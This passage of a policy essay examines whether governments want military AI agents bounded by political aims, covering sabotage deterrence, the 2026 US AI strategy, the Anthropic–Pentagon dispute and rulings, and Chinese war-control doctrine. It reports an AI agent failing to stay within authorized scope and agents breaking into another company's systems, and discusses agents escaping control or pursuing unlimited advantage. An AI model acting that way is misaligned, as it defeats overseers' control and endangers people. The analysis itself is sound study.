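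3. It openly attacks data centers or their power supply through computer networks.
4. It strikes them with missiles or other physical weapons.
5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that each state must expect others to disable any bid for dominance before it succeeds, because data centers are hard to protect. They recommend that governments agree on what each level of attack means, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. This resembles limited war because a state would use a restricted attack only to stop one project, and both sides would recognize which steps would escalate the conflict.

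One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the harm and depends on a guess about what a project will achieve. Suppose that losing the race to a rival's project and starting a war would each mean a loss of 1,000 points. Sabotage would certainly stop the project but would carry a 0.10 chance of starting a war. A state would then expect to gain from sabotage whenever it thought the project's chance of success was above 0.10. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether the same project was above that threshold.

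The limit also lacks an obvious line like the Yalu River, because the same data center might run chatbots in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon. Timing is another problem. Sabotage might come too late to stop a very fast breakthrough, and rivals might be able to match one that was slow enough to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better answer to the problem of where to draw the line than to the problem of timing, because inspections could make it easier to tell what a data center is doing. The threat of sabotage may discourage the most open bids for dominance, but it could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent.

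A state might also lose control of its own AI system, a danger that rivals share. In the example, losing control would make advancing riskier, since it could destroy the winner too. This should encourage restraint, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders would accept a risk above 10% if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic test, before which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, over 30,000 times lower than 10%.

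### The stakes of a war and the stakes of a race

Most of the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe lies in a long competition over AI, in which a state could lose its independence. A particular war may be about one province. If officials design an agent for that competition and then use it in the war, the agent may act as if the state's independence were at stake.

In the three-course example, an agent that assumed an L of 1,000 and a loss of 300 from a wider war would advance to the far frontier. If the enemy posed no threat to the nation's survival, the government would get −20 points instead of the 85 available from holding the border. Officials would have to set L again for each war, watched by commanders who might prefer a high figure because it gives them more freedom.

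A state can also compete hard over AI without giving any agent an unlimited military goal. Research, chips and factories determine who leads, and none of them requires an agent that keeps attacking after it has restored a border. Hendrycks and colleagues want armed forces to adopt AI quickly in command and control, but with explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, so that a small machine error does not grow into a war before anyone can intervene.

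A war over Taiwan would directly affect the competition in AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion could give China a decisive lead. American leaders who believed this might treat the war as a struggle for national survival, and Chinese leaders might do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that countries build chip factories at home. If the United States depended less on Taiwan's factories, its leaders would have less reason to see losing those factories as a threat to national survival, and more room to keep the war limited.

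## Whether governments ask for bounded military AI

The American government already describes military AI as a race. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The strategy is useful for checking whether a government wants its AI agents to stop once they have gained enough military advantage.

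### What the American strategy asks for

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force that keeps its lead over every rival and makes American troops "more lethal and efficient". He ordered seven projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. Agent Network, the project closest to the agents discussed here, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Other projects are to discover new ways of fighting with AI, speed up simulations of war, and turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

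Through Project Grant, Hegseth wants to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Johnson's advisers wanted something similar from the bombing of North Vietnam. Hegseth doesn't explain the project further, so the resemblance may be only in the wording.

Hegseth is much clearer about speed. He writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", and he makes no exception for agents that plan campaigns. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Imperfect alignment can do more harm in such an agent than in a program that summarizes emails, because the agent could pursue military advantage at the expense of what the government wants from the war.

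Under the strategy, officials are also to measure how quickly each project puts AI into use, how often people use it, and its "mission impact". The figures for use and impact will largely decide which projects get more money. Mission impact could include progress toward a political object, but Hegseth leaves the definition to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Usage is far easier to count than mission impact, just as the number of fishing boats searched was easy to count in Vietnam.

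Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and he tells officials to remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification. A month is probably too short to learn how a new model behaves late in a long campaign, which is when the models in Drinkall's study had become more tolerant of civilian harm.

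The memorandum contains nothing about how wars end, how an agent might widen a war, or when an agent should stop. This omission is weaker evidence of what the government wants than it may seem, because Hegseth was writing about buying and adopting software, he put some initiatives in classified annexes, and commanders normally receive their limits in separate orders. He also never asks for an agent that seeks unlimited advantage. Dominance is his goal for the department, and an engineer would still have to decide what each agent should pursue. But a company that read the strategy to learn what its customer wanted would find many requests for speed and none for an agent that stops when it has done enough.

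An older American policy, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, did set bounds. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. A weapon had to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask its operator before continuing. These requirements combine a side constraint, a stopping rule and a duty to ask. However, the directive was about weapons selecting and attacking targets, so a planning agent could still recommend one offensive after another, each within its own time and area. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't mention the directive, but it orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

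Purchases show less about objectives than these documents do. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype in which AI agents help military staffs draft plans and test them in simulations. Scale and other companies advertise such products as "agentic warfare" and promise faster planning under human oversight. This advertising is good evidence of what is for sale, but not of how well the agents plan or what they would do after achieving a limited aim.

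### The dispute with Anthropic

Under Hegseth's strategy, the department is also not to accept AI companies' limits on lawful military use. It must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and new AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused those terms.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every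 restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's main reason for limiting the use of its models in weapons was reliability. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. It offered to work with the department on improving them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing military operations. The company also held that giving up the limits would contradict its values and the purpose for which its founders had created it, an objection that better engineering would not remove.

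The department's main reason was that suppliers should not have authority over its operations. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the same argument, writing that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

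Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, describes wider restrictions than the court does. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If so, Anthropic would have been of little use to Agent Network. In the court's account of the negotiations, only two restrictions remained.

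At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them. On February 26 Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

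### Two rulings on one refusal

Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

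On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the results could differ. The statute in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

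According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries and similar threats, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

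The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the limits in the military version's usage policy existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the department used the model. The majority in Washington stressed that the company could train its restrictions into a model. Both descriptions can be right, because a supplier that has no access to a model after delivery has still shaped what it will refuse. The refusals described in Lin's ruling are weak evidence that the military version would have failed in combat, because they came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

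On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. The exclusion stands for now. By September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy "military-tuned" models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

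### Who should set the bounds

Limited war theory mostly supports the government on authority. Political leaders are supposed to control the war, and a supplier would weaken that control if it could decide in the middle of a campaign what its product would do. MacArthur weakened political control by pressing for a wider war, and a company could weaken it by preventing an operation that ministers had good reason to order. Anthropic did not claim such a power. Amodei said the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

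But in the theory, political leaders control force so that they can fit the fighting to a purpose. "Any lawful use" removes the supplier's limits without replacing them with political ones. The law usually permits far more than a limited aim requires. All three courses in the earlier example, including the advance to the far frontier, could be lawful. The department still has to write the narrower limits itself, for each war and each agent.

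Neither Anthropic nor the American government argued about what goals an agent should pursue. Anthropic's rule on weapons restricts the means of using force. It would exclude a fully autonomous gun that guarded one bridge for one hour, although that task is tightly bounded. It would not obviously exclude an agent that pursued only military advantage and proposed a new offensive every morning for officers to approve. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about whether the government wants bounds on military AI, although it is good evidence that the government won't let a supplier set them.

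The appeals court's reasoning points to a difficulty for bounded agents. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. An agent that stops at a limit looks broken to a commander who did not expect it to stop. Governments will probably accept a stopping rule only if they wrote it themselves and their officers know when it will apply.

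An unpredictable model can also do too much. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas treated this as a reason to trust the department's caution about Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason to be cautious about a model with fewer restrictions.

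The Pentagon apparently found Anthropic's models worth using in a war even though they were sold with two firm limits, which complicates the government's case. The United States was fighting Iran during the dispute, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used the models to support operations there even after talks with the company collapsed. The military said that people made the final decisions.

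### An agent that its developer held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the agent had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. An agent with that fault might treat the geographic limits of a military operation as optional.

The decision shows that a developer can detect the problem and give up an important product because of it, at least for a while. OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful that autumn. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and it would have released the model to the public. A defense ministry would use such a model against an enemy, possibly while losing. The ministry might accept the same fault if the model found targets faster than anything else it had, particularly if it believed that moving too slowly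 was the greater risk.

But generals may insist on an agent that obeys orders even if they have no interest in limited war, because one that exceeds its authority could attack the wrong unit or reveal an operation early. An obedient agent can still pursue as much advantage as its orders allow.

### War control in Chinese doctrine

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have their own theory of keeping war within political limits, which they call war control. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook whose 2001 edition appeared in English in 2005, defines the term broadly. It says leaders should try to prevent a war, limit its scale and intensity if it begins, and end it on favorable terms. During the fighting, they should adjust the military aims, targets, pace and area of operations to suit the political purpose.

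Much of this would have been familiar to Osgood, but war control does not necessarily mean restraint. The aim in the textbook is to make the greatest gains at the least cost, and PLA doctrine strongly emphasizes seizing the initiative early, partly by attacking the enemy's information systems. Chinese planners may regard a sudden blow against satellites and command networks as a way to keep a war short. But an opponent who could no longer see his own forces might conclude that a much larger attack had begun. An AI agent told to seize and keep the initiative would also have no obvious point at which to stop.

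PLA writers expect AI to speed up command, and they call the result "intelligentized" warfare. Some also worry about control. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found that Chinese defense experts were concerned that AI systems could be untrustworthy and cause escalation. These are the concerns of war control applied to AI, but they are not a doctrine about what an agent's objective should be.

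The Chinese government came closer to asking for bounded military AI in 2018, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It listed five features of the weapons it wanted to restrict, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that the weapon could teach itself to go beyond what people expected of it. On paper, China objects to agents that cannot be stopped, but its description is so narrow that few weapons would ever meet it. An agent that sought every advantage until someone switched it off would fall outside the description because it could be stopped. The PLA also reveals little about the objectives of the systems it buys, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its purchases follow its doctrine.

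### What governments appear to want

The evidence that governments want bounded agents comes mainly from rules about weapons. The American directive of 2023 and the Chinese position of 2018 both reflect a wish to be able to stop a machine, and the directive also limits the time and area of each attack. Armed forces have reason to want this ability whatever they think of limited war, because a weapon that can't be stopped endangers its owner. Neither document requires an agent to stop once the government has achieved its political object.

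American statements in 2026 fit better with a wish for the most capable tools available, under political command. Hegseth asks for speed and lethality, rejects limits set by suppliers, and leaves the rest to the law and the chain of command. This is close to Moltke's view of the general's role. A government with this view would not think it was giving up political control. If the agent obeyed promptly and a minister watched it closely, the government might be right, until the agent's actions ended a limit that both sides had been observing.

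Governments' purchases suggest that they have hardly faced the choice between a military agent that stops once the political aim is achieved and one that keeps seeking advantage. The publicly known American agents mostly help with office work or draft plans for staffs, and officers still decide whether to carry out the plans. If such an agent has a poor objective, it produces a poor recommendation that someone can reject. The choice becomes pressing when an agent directs operations for days with little supervision. No public document shows officials comparing the two kinds of agent.

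Most plausibly, American leaders want tools that maximize military advantage and assume that the chain of command will impose limits, though they have not tested that assumption on an agent that runs a campaign. China's doctrine gives its leaders more explicit reasons to want limits, but there is less evidence of what they buy. A contract that required a planning agent to stay within limits set by its government, and a test of whether it would do so when exceeding them offered an easy victory, would be better evidence that a government wants bounded agents than any strategy or declaration so far.
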